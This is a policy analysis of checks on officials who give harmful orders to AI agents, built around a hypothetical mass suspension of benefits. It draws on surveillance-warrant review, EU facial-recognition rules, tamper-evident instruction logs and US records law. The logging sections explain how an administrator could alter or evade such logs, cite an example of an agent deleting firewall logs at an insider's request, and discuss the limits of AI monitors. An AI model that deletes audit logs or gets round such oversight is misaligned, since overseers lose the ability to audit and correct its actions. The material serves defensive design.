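Suppose the rule requires one approver from the benefits agency and one from the agency that owns the tax records. At nine in the evening, the system shows both approvers that 40,000 people will lose their payments in the morning, that the list was made by matching tax records with travel records, and that nobody has verified the matches or notified the people on it. An approver who knows the 1988 act could refuse within minutes, without judging the agency head's motives. Much of the protection here comes from the clear legal rule, which the approver makes harder to ignore.

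If the agencies already had a valid agreement and had sent the notices, the approvers would have to judge whether the list was accurate. They couldn't read 40,000 files, but they could read a random sample chosen by the system rather than the agency head. If 2,000 people on the list were honest claimants, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes a file, five caseworkers could check the sample in two hours. The caseworkers would also know about the order, which would restore a little of the friction that the AI agents had removed.

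The arrangement would work reasonably well against an agency head acting alone. If a president wanted the payments stopped, the odds would move toward those of the correlated case or worse. The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal that Congress approve government AI in designated high-risk areas before the executive branch deploys it. Congress's approval would settle whether agents may suspend benefits at all, but not whether they should carry out a particular order that night. A judge could examine the individual order.

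## What double-lock warrants and surveillance courts have shown

In Britain and the United States, judges already approve some secret government actions, mostly wiretaps and hacking, before they happen. Their records are probably the best evidence on whether an approver outside the executive branch would stop an abusive order to an AI agent.

### How the British double lock works

A British minister who wants to intercept someone's messages needs a judge to agree. This rule, known as the double lock, comes from the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which also covers government hacking ("equipment interference") and bulk data collection. An agency such as MI5, the domestic security service, applies for a warrant, and a Secretary of State decides whether to issue it. A Judicial Commissioner, who must be a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the decision. For police hacking, a chief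 constable takes the minister's place.

The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as national security, and whether the surveillance is proportionate to its aim. Commissioners apply the same principles as courts in judicial review, so they mainly ask whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, but they must also examine it closely enough to protect privacy. A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system, to decide.

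In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant alone. A commissioner must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after the minister issued it. A refusal ends the warrant, with no appeal, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. But the refusal doesn't make the earlier surveillance unlawful. Before deciding what happens to the material, the commissioner must consider any arguments from the minister and the agency, but the target, who normally doesn't know about the warrant, has no right to be heard.

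Warrants to intercept a legislator's communications also need the prime minister's approval, under the section of the Act headed *Members of Parliament etc*. In urgent cases when the prime minister can't give that approval, the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets someone the prime minister has designated give it, unless that person is the minister seeking the warrant. Since the prime minister leads the government that minister belongs to, this step does more to stop a minister acting alone than to stop a government that wants to spy on its opponents.

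Commissioners have much more job security than an agency head's staff. The prime minister appoints them for three-year terms but normally can't remove one without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Their funding is less secure: the Home Office, whose warrants they review, cut the budget of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) by about 4% for 2025/26, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO also reduced the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each works from 90 to 80 a year.

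### Refusals, urgent cases and errors in Britain

In 2024, commissioners refused 13 of roughly 7,200 applications that needed their approval, or about 0.2%. All 13 refusals fell into four categories:

| Type of application | Considered | Refused | Issued urgently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 | 264 |
| Hacking of a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 | 565 |
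| Use of bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 | not given |
| Keeping confidential lawyer-client material | 144 | 3 | not given |

Commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases, and they approved most of these after the applicant explained or revised the request. Even if none of the refusals were among these cases, commissioners questioned or refused only about one application in 70. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) said that commissioners had again refused few applications the year before.

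Police and other bodies make far more requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). IPCO's staff, not its judges, decide most of these. In 2024 they authorized 291,345 requests and rejected 65, but returned 29,129, about 9% of their decisions, for more work. The most common reason was that the applicant hadn't shown the data was necessary.

By April 2024, applicants were also marking 25% of these requests for a decision within six working hours, more than double the share in 2019. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing this grade, which is meant for urgent operations, and worked with the police to bring the share down to 18% by November. About 9% of interception warrants and 19% of hacking warrants were issued urgently. These figures aren't evidence that anyone abused urgent warrants, but an agency head who wanted 40,000 payments stopped by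 morning would call her order urgent.

Errors come to light mostly because agencies report their own. The intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222. IPCO classed none as serious, meaning that none caused significant harm to a person who ought to be told. Many were typing mistakes that MI5 found through stricter checks on its own staff, so the rise may partly reflect better detection. A more telling case began when MI5 found that it still had access to a covert camera after the authorization had ended. It then found ten more cases in which cameras had kept taking pictures too long, because nothing in the equipment enforced the authorizations' limits. AI agents could repeat this failure if their permissions didn't expire automatically.

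Reviewers also need access to the documents that applications cite. After a November 2023 inspection, the Commissioner's staff asked the Foreign Office for assessments it had cited in applications for overseas operations. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, the first time any public authority had done so. The Commissioner made a formal demand under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary released the documents that September. The Commissioner might never have seen them without the power to compel disclosure, and perhaps without the change of minister.

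### The American surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after revelations that presidents had used the intelligence agencies to spy on domestic opponents. The Chief Justice selects its 11 members from sitting federal district judges, and one judge hears each application. To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy. The Attorney General or a senior deputy must approve the application first.

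Normally only the government appears before the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its lawyers usually send a draft application about a week ahead, and the court's legal staff raise questions, so the government can fix or withdraw a weak application before a judge formally rules. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side when a case raises a new legal question.

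In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance immediately, but must tell a judge and file an application within seven days. If the court then refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it learned, except to prevent death or serious injury. The time limit is longer than Britain's, but the rule on using the material is stricter, because British commissioners can let an agency keep it.

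The Justice Department's annual reports counted 11 refusals out of more than 33,900 applications to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court between 1979 and 2012, but those figures left out most of what happened at the draft stage. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4% of applications over a three-month period had changed substantively because of the court's questions.

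The federal courts' administrative office later began publishing fuller figures. In 2018, the last full year before the Carter Page report, the court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, denied 42 in part and 30 in full. Counting partial denials, it refused 5.5% of applications, compared with 0.2% in Britain. The American count is broader, though, because it includes some applications the government withdrew after learning that a judge would deny them.

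### The Carter Page applications

The surveillance court's best-documented failure involved Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. In October 2016 the FBI got an order to wiretap him, and it had the order renewed three times. A different judge signed each of the four orders.

In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The renewals also left out that a person who had supplied much of the evidence had contradicted parts of it. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source, and later pleaded guilty to making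 a false statement. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretap, but considered the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The department conceded that at least the last two wiretap orders had no valid basis.

To prevent such mistakes, the FBI already required agents to keep a file supporting every factual claim. When the inspector general's staff checked 29 other applications in 2020, they couldn't get files for four of them and found errors or unsupported claims in all of the other 25. The department later judged only a handful of these errors material, so the Page case was probably much worse than usual. But the surveillance court's review hadn't caught the problems in any of these applications. Investigators found them only long after the wiretaps, when they could compare the applications with the FBI's own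 records.

### Approving the program but not the search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that this affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit the categories of intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the program and its rules but not the individual targets.

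The collection also includes messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and FBI agents can search the results for a particular American. The worst abuses happened in these searches. A court opinion made public in 2023 described more than 278,000 FBI searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021, that broke rules the court had approved. According to a coalition letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, the people searched for included protesters on the left and right, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress and their staff.

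The FBI then changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. A 2024 law generally required a supervisor or lawyer to approve these searches. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, according to the Director of National Intelligence's office. FBI Director Kash Patel now says that over 99% of searches comply with the rules.

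Those figures may leave out a good deal. A court ruling that the government has not released reportedly criticized agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, such searches escaped audits and the annual count. A 99% compliance rate is weak evidence of compliance if the violations fall outside the audited sample. Macon (2026) reports in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* that the court issued the ruling on 17 March and that the legal deadline to declassify it passed on 13 September.

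An ordinary court has also disagreed with the surveillance court, which had repeatedly accepted warrantless searches of Section 702 data under the approved rules. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search that data for a defendant's messages, though she let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. She had heard from a defense lawyer, and although this is only one case, it suggests that hearing both sides can change how a court rules.

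### Section 702 and the oversight board in late 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026 after efforts to extend it temporarily failed, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The surveillance has continued because the law allows it until the court's latest annual approval ends in mid-March 2027.

In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029. The bill would have required FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, and the Director of National Intelligence's office to review those searches monthly. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Reformers want a judge to approve the searches.

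By November, the administration was asking Congress to renew the surveillance power before the new Democratic majorities took over in January, since they would probably demand stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Some senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted a quick renewal, but Congress had not passed one as of mid-November. The deadline at least gives reformers leverage they wouldn't have over a permanent power.

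Meanwhile, the program has largely lost an independent reviewer, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body Congress set up to review counterterrorism programs. In 2023 the board recommended, by three votes to two, that a judge approve searches for Americans. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum, so the board couldn't open investigations or issue reports in its own name. A district judge ruled two of the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling weeks later. The surveillance court continued to operate during this time, and the president cannot fire its judges.

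### Rubber stamps or better preparation

Critics read low refusal rates as proof that judges approve whatever they are given. Defenders reply that officials prepare applications more carefully because they know a judge will review them, so bad ones are never submitted. A low refusal rate alone can't show which side is right, because both explanations predict it.

How often reviewers return or change applications is more informative. In 2024, five years after independent review of communications data began, IPCO's staff were still returning about one request in eleven, often over a point as basic as necessity. The American court changed about a fifth of applications in 2018. Reviewers who make that many changes are reading what they approve. The evidence is weaker for the British judges, who questioned few warrants. The ministers' own officials may have removed the bad ones first, or the judges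 may defer to ministers on national security. IPCO attributes the small number to applicants' good understanding of the law, but it has an interest in saying so.

Better preparation also has a limit, because it improves applications only from officials who want to comply. The Page applications had flaws that nobody could have seen by reading them, so even a careful judge would have approved them. Overseers could test the process more directly by slipping a few deliberately defective applications among real ones, as Anthropic did with programmers, or by checking a random sample against the underlying files. The inspector general's check of 29 applications came close to such a test, and its results were poor.

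On balance, the records support the systems' defenders on routine cases and their critics on deception. The records offer little evidence of how either system would handle a head of government determined to misuse it, partly because such a leader might avoid the judge altogether.

### Approving each use of facial recognition

Article 5(3) of the EU's AI Act requires prior approval for police use of one type of AI system, live facial recognition. The Act generally bans police from using it in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Before each use under an exception, police need authorization from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. The court or authority must find, on objective evidence or clear indications,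 that the use is necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, area and targets.

In an urgent case, police can start using the system without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Officials may not make a decision that harms a person legally based only on the system's output. These rules have applied since February 2025, unlike the two-person check on biometric matches, which the EU postponed. But a country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so there is little experience to judge them by.

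Article 5(3) is a closer model for AI orders than a yearly program approval, because the authority rules on each use. The article also requires the police to undo more of an unauthorized use than British law does, but it can't catch a request that leaves out inconvenient facts.

### What carries over to AI orders

Suppose the agency head in the benefits order had to persuade a judge at nine in the evening, and the judge heard only from her. If she described the list as the result of a fraud investigation and didn't mention that nobody had verified the matches, the judge would be missing important information, as were the four judges who approved the Page wiretaps.

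The court could be better informed in two ways. The software could send the judge the agents' stored proposal, as it would for a second approver, instead of the agency's summary. The official seeking approval would still give her own account of her reasons, but she could no longer misdescribe the action. The court could also hear from the claimants' side. A wiretap is useless if the target knows about it, but benefit claimants can usually be notified without defeating the purpose of the action, as the 1988 matching law assumes. Where notice would let thieves empty the accounts, the court could appoint a lawyer to speak for the claimants.

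AI may also weaken the incentive to prepare. IPCO now examines AI tools that support applications. An official can use such a tool to make a weak case read well, and a reviewer looking for gaps in the reasoning would find fewer, even if the facts were no better.

Judges could handle the volume if they ruled only on the gravest orders. At 2024 levels, Britain's 13 commissioners would average about seven decisions per scheduled workday, not counting inspections. A system of that size could handle a few hundred mass suspensions a year. It could not handle every instruction to an AI agent, and staff would end up deciding hundreds of thousands of requests.

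Speed is a bigger problem. If the agency head used a British-style urgent procedure on a Thursday evening, the judge could have until the end of Tuesday to rule, and the payments would have stopped on Friday morning. Even the EU's 24-hour limit would not prevent that. But an AI order is often easier to reverse than a wiretap, because an agency can restore a payment but can't undo having read a private message. An urgent procedure for AI should therefore require the agency to undo everything if the judge refuses. People who missed their rent in the meantime would also need compensation.

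Section 702 also shows that a judge needs to review the specific order, not just the system's general rules. A court that reviewed an agency's fraud-detection system once a year would approve those rules, much as the surveillance court does, and officials could then use the system against anyone they chose. FBI agents made their improper searches in a system whose rules a court had approved. A judge would have to approve the order to suspend 40,000 payments, and the law would have to define that order by its effect. Otherwise an official could stop the payments without a judge's approval by telling the AI agents to mark the accounts "under review", much as filter tools let agencies read Americans' messages without recording a search.

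## Can instructions to AI be logged so that no official can alter the log?

Judges, approvers and auditors can check an order to an AI agent only if someone kept a reliable record of it. The officials whose instructions are logged often control the computers that store the log, and no software can stop an administrator with full control of a machine from changing what is on it. But engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that outsiders can detect any later change or deletion, as long as some of the evidence is stored where the official can't reach it.

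### What an entry must hold

An ordinary computer log might show that a certain account changed 40,000 payment records at 2:10 a.m. It wouldn't show who decided on the change or on what legal basis. An entry in an instruction log needs more:

| Field | In the benefits order | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The agency head, under her own login | Whether she or an aide gave the order |
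| Authority claimed | A section of a fraud statute | Whether that section allows the order |
| Exact instruction | The words she typed and any files she attached | Whether the approvers saw an accurate version |
| Model version | The vendor's model and its release date | Whether someone swapped the model |
| Settings | Standing instructions and access permissions at the time | Whether someone loosened them beforehand |
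| Data used | Tax and travel records, and why the agency holds them | Whether the agency could lawfully match them |
| Actions taken | 40,000 suspensions, with times | What the agency would have to undo |
| Approvals | Who approved or refused, and what they saw | Whether the required people agreed |

Existing software is least likely to record the legal authority an official claims for an instruction, which is the gap Blycha and colleagues found in current protocols. An official who has to enter a legal basis may get it wrong or make it up, but she has to commit to one before she acts, and her lawyers can't quietly replace it with a better one after someone sues.

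The system should write the entry before it runs the instruction. Otherwise a well-timed shutdown could leave 40,000 suspended payments and no order.

### Hashes and chains

The digest that an approver signs under multi-party authorization is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 32-byte hash, whether the text is one word or the whole tax code. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

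Storing a hash next to each entry isn't enough, because an administrator could delete both. A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, numbers the entries and calculates

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Checking software recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, which could be a missing number, a link that doesn't match the previous entry, or contents that don't match their hash.

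An administrator can get around a hash chain by changing an entry and then recalculating every later hash. For a log of a million entries, this takes a computer seconds and leaves the chain consistent. Only a copy of the latest hash, saved elsewhere before the change, would expose the alteration, as *aiAuthZ* acknowledges.

In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee suggested a partial remedy in a report that *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, cites. The logging machine protects its entries with a secret key that it changes regularly, erasing the old keys. An intruder who breaks in at midnight can't forge entries from nine o'clock. This is less useful against an official whose own staff set up the machine, since they could have kept the first key.

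### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, a reader has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left.

An inclusion proof lets a judge confirm that an entry is in the log without seeing the other entries. In a log of eight entries, the agency proves that entry 3 is included by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The judge hashes entry 3 herself, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as she read it. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

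A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the older part of a log as it grew. Suppose the judge saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The agency gives her the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes it together with her saved root, and the result should match the new root. If someone has altered entry 2 in the meantime, the two won't match.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed structures like this for logs in 2009, and their proofs took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026). The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, whose specification the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2013. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, but a dishonest or careless issuer can give one to an impostor. Issuers therefore record certificates in public logs,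 where the site's owner can spot a false one. These logs now cover billions of certificates, so scale shouldn't be an obstacle for a government. Secrecy might be an obstacle, because anyone can read a certificate log, while few people should be able to read an agency's instructions.

### Outside witnesses

An agency could still keep two logs, one that includes the benefits order and one that omits it, to show a judge. Each log would have its own root and pass all the tests so far.

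Outside witnesses can prevent an agency from showing different readers conflicting versions of the log. A witness is an independent body that receives each new root (a hash that summarizes the whole log) and signs it only if it is consistent with the last root it signed. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so the agency may need only one corrupt witness who signs both. If four of five must sign, the agency would need at least three corrupt witnesses, but any two witnesses could then hold up the log by going offline.

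Witnesses see only hashes and the number of entries, not the instructions, so even a secret office could use them. A court clerk's office, an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, could each run a witness cheaply. Five witnesses would offer much less protection if they all answered to the president.

If the agency sends out a root every hour, an aide has up to an hour to rewrite an entry before any witness has signed a root that covers it. For high-stakes actions, the system could wait to act until the witnesses have signed. This would normally take seconds, because the witnesses' computers check only the hashes and nobody has to judge the instruction.

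### Deleting the benefits order

Suppose the agency head types her order at 9:04 p.m. The system records it as entry 812,440, and the witnesses sign a root that covers it. The agents then read the records, draw up the list and suspend the payments, adding log entries at each step. A week later the log has 1,048,576 entries, a reporter is asking questions, and the agency head tells an aide with administrator rights to delete the order from the log.

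If the aide deletes the entry, the numbering jumps from 812,439 to 812,441. If he renumbers the later entries, their hashes no longer match. He can recalculate all 236,136 hashes so that the agency's log looks intact, but its root won't match the one the witnesses signed, and he can't produce a consistency proof to connect the two.

The mismatch proves that someone changed the log, but it doesn't recover the order. The aide could even destroy the entire log, and nobody could restore it, though everyone would notice. Preserving the contents requires either a copy outside the agency or write-once storage that blocks deletion until a set date and is administered by someone other than the aide.

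The system could also send the second approver a copy of the entry with its 20 hashes. He could then prove months later that the log contained that exact order when the witnesses signed the root, even if the agency had erased everything it held.

### What the log would miss

The agency head could phone in her order and have the aide type it. The log would then name the aide. He might tell investigators who called him, but nothing in the log would confirm it. She could also have the list made on an AI system that keeps no log. Programming the payment database to reject any change without a matching log entry would block an unlogged suspension of payments, but not the analysis behind it.

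A log that no one can alter can still contain false statements. If the agency head describes the names on her list as "confirmed fraud", the hashes prove only that she wrote it. The surveillance court had the same problem with the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, which contained inaccurate statements. The log would at least show who made the false claim and when, so an investigator could compare it with the case files.

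The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released with American and other allied agencies in May 2026, recommends giving AI agents no write access to logs and requiring human approval before any log is deleted. It gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A separate gateway should record each action as it passes through, and auditors should treat the agent's own explanation as unverified.

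Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps none of the instructions or answers. That protects secrets, but it leaves no second copy to compare with the agency's log. The agency's own logging may be optional. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells administrators to turn on the recording of prompts and answers, which they can presumably also turn off. Turning it off should require a second person's approval. The system could also write an empty entry every minute so that gaps in the log would stand out.

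Attackers would also want a complete log, because it would contain taxpayers' details, confidential legal questions and passwords that people paste into chatbots. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that the prompts, documents and access keys inside agent systems attract attackers. Agencies can strip out passwords before recording an entry and encrypt the rest, but removing the sensitive parts of an order would defeat the purpose of the log.

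### How much storage it would take

A rough estimate for several million users depends on assumptions like these, which are invented but probably generous, given the Pentagon's figures for daily use:

| | Chat requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Use on each of 250 working days | 3 million people, 20 requests each | 1 million tasks, 100 steps each |
| Entries a year | 15 billion | 25 billion |
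| Size of an entry | 20 kilobytes | 50 kilobytes |
| Storage for a year's entries | 300 terabytes | 1,250 terabytes |

Storing one copy of the year's 1,550 terabytes would cost about $372,000 a year, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The Merkle tree would add less than 3 terabytes, and an inclusion proof would contain 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes.

Storing duplicate files could make logging much more expensive. If an agent opened a 5-megabyte case file at every step and the log kept a new copy each time, the logs for agent tasks alone would take up 125,000 terabytes and cost about $30 million a year. The agency should store the file once and record its hash at each step.

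Besides disk space, agencies pay for software that searches the logs and for people who understand them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agent logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured.

### Checking a log without reading all of it

Most people who check a log don't need to read the instructions in it. The agency can encrypt each entry and publish only the log's root hashes. A witness can then confirm that nobody has altered the log, and a judge can order the agency to decrypt a single entry without opening the rest. An outsider could guess a short instruction, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

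Sealing also lets an agency delete private information without breaking the log. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's contents and the system's decision, not the encrypted text. The agency can therefore erase old text and still verify the rest of the chain, and the log records the erasure as a new entry. But an official could also use this to destroy the words of an order and keep only the record that the system approved it. Someone outside her command should have to agree to any early erasure.

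Overseers also need to know which log entries to ask for. Forethought proposes automatic alerts, which could go to bodies such as the surveillance court or congressional committees. The software could send an alert for any order that stops more than 1,000 payments, any use of the emergency override, and the first time anyone matches two sets of records. Each alert could contain only the entry number and the rule that triggered it. An overseer would then have to ask for the text of the entry, and which overseers could get it is a legal question.

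AI systems could also read the log and look for subtler problems. Forethought thinks AI is in principle much easier to audit than people, because it "thinks out loud" and leaves records. But if a monitor wrongly flagged one entry in 10,000, the log in the estimate above would produce 4 million false alarms a year, enough to occupy about 370 full-time staff at ten minutes each. Automatic flags are therefore more practical for actions that change records or affect many people than for every conversation. Whoever controls the flagging rules could also quietly remove one, so changes to the rules belong in the log too.

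### OMB's 2026 logging rules

Federal rules already require agencies to keep logs, but mainly to catch hackers. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 22 May 2026) requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year, though federal records laws may require them to keep some material longer. The logs must help show which identity performed an operation, what data it accessed, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges. The memorandum doesn't mention instructions to AI systems. It also exempts national security systems and certain defense and intelligence systems, where an abusive order could do the most harm.

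Agencies don't have to regularly hash their logs to protect against tampering until they reach the third of four maturity levels, which they must do by early July 2027. Two-step approval for disposing of old logs comes at the fourth level, which has no deadline. M-26-14 doesn't require agencies to send their hashes to anyone outside, so the administrators who hold the logs could also hold the hashes. After a suspected break-in, agencies must share logs on request with the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, both of which are in the executive branch. That requirement wouldn't cover an unlawful order that an agency head gives through her own account, because that isn't a break-in.

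CISA's compliance guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, comes closer to an instruction log. CISA published it on 20 August 2026 and gave civilian agencies until 18 November to submit their plans (Edwards 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). According to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, it tells agencies to log users' prompts, standing instructions, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's origins. Barmettler's company sells compliance services, so he has some reason to stress how much is new. If his summary is right, the guidance covers most of the fields an entry needs, but he doesn't mention the authority claimed for an instruction or its approvals. The guidance also distinguishes ordinary logs from evidence that nobody can change (Help Net Security, *CISA's logging guidance works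 beyond government*), but each agency appears to choose which logs get the stronger protection.

Agencies may be slow to comply. The GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top logging level under the previous memorandum, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). OMB now says that keeping vast amounts of data was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. It cancelled the old rules the day it issued the new ones. Nick Leiserson, a former Biden administration official, complained in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) that the immediate cancellation gave agencies a reason to neglect logging for six months or more.

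No government seems to have publicly tested an instruction log for AI with outside witnesses. The nearest precedent is probably Estonia's use of hash trees to protect some state registers, but registers change much less often than AI agents act. *Right to History* claimed in February 2026 that nobody had applied the Certificate Transparency approach to AI agents' actions at the operating-system level. Researchers have since published several designs for agent logs, but these don't show whether an agency would keep its log running if the agency head wanted it off. A benefits agency could test this fairly cheaply by logging only mass suspensions, sending the hash tree roots to a court clerk and the GAO, and asking an inspector general's staff to try to delete an entry unnoticed.

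## Which instructions to AI must the law preserve?

An instruction log is a safeguard only for the entries an agency has to keep. In the United States, the Federal Records Act sets out what agencies must keep, and the Presidential Records Act does the same for the president, the vice president and their staffs. In 2026 the National Archives explained how it thinks the Federal Records Act applies to AI, and the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional.

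### The Federal Records Act

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to "make and preserve" records that adequately document their decisions, policies and essential transactions, among other things. If an agency head stops 40,000 payments with a phone call, someone still has to write that decision down.

The Act defines a record as recorded information, in any format, that an agency makes or receives under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also be information that the agency has preserved or that is "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because it is useful. Nearly every prompt that an employee types for work meets the first requirement, so arguments about AI are mostly about whether a prompt is worth preserving.

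Agencies may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved and that sets how long to keep each kind. They can destroy a "transitory" record, one that they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they have no more use for it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, one that they used to create a later record, once the later one exists. They don't need a schedule to destroy material that isn't a record.

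Enforcement is weak. If someone unlawfully removes records and the agency head does nothing, the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, can only notify Congress or ask the Attorney General, who answers to the president, to act. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted these limits in *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a ruling on the Presidential Records Act, which gives the Archivist even less power. In the benefits order, the agency head typed the prompt and would also be responsible for recovering it if it went missing.

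### What the National Archives told agencies

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August. It interprets the existing definition of a federal record, so a prompt's status depends mainly on what happens to it afterwards. Agencies are to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into their systems, controlled it, or need it for legal or business reasons.

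| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and either circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only for the employee's own convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails | Captured and used by the agency, for example in an investigation | Merely retained in the AI system, or kept to jog an employee's memory |
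| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified for it | Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini |

The exception for "personal convenience" comes from the rules on rough notes and private calendars. The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks an AI platform preliminary questions for a white paper and turns on the audit trail in case she needs to look back. Her assignment changes, and she never uses the answers or shows them to anyone. Her questions are probably not records. That seems sensible, since few people would want the government to keep every abandoned line of research.

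The exception is a bigger problem when the user is powerful, because others may be unable to tell whether she relied on an answer. The guidance also treats a prompt as a likely record only if an agency system has captured it. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that a vendor's platform passively retains. An agency that captures less therefore has fewer AI records to keep, although it must still document its decisions in some form.

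Audit trails have a similar problem. An agency can log everything its employees do on its AI platform without the log being a record. In the Archives' example, the log becomes a record when the security department extracts part of it to investigate an employee. So the records law begins to protect the log at about the time an investigation starts. Until then, the agency may be free to delete it unless another rule applies, such as OMB's requirement to keep security logs for a year.

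The Archives lists five common uses of AI: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. An agent that suspends payments does none of these. The Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. Each agency has "principal responsibility" for deciding whether its AI material is a record. It may consult the Archives about a particular case, but the guidance doesn't require it to.

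An agency can use this freedom to keep more. The Archives suggests that an agency might preserve every prompt its staff use to search for documents with AI, in case they later have to describe the search to a court.

### The Army's broader rule

The Army had already gone much further. On 26 August 2025, its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed a memorandum that requires the owners of Army applications to identify, retain and secure all user interactions with AI tools as official records, including prompts and AI-generated content, according to ExecutiveGov. They must also be able to produce AI records when a member of the public requests them.

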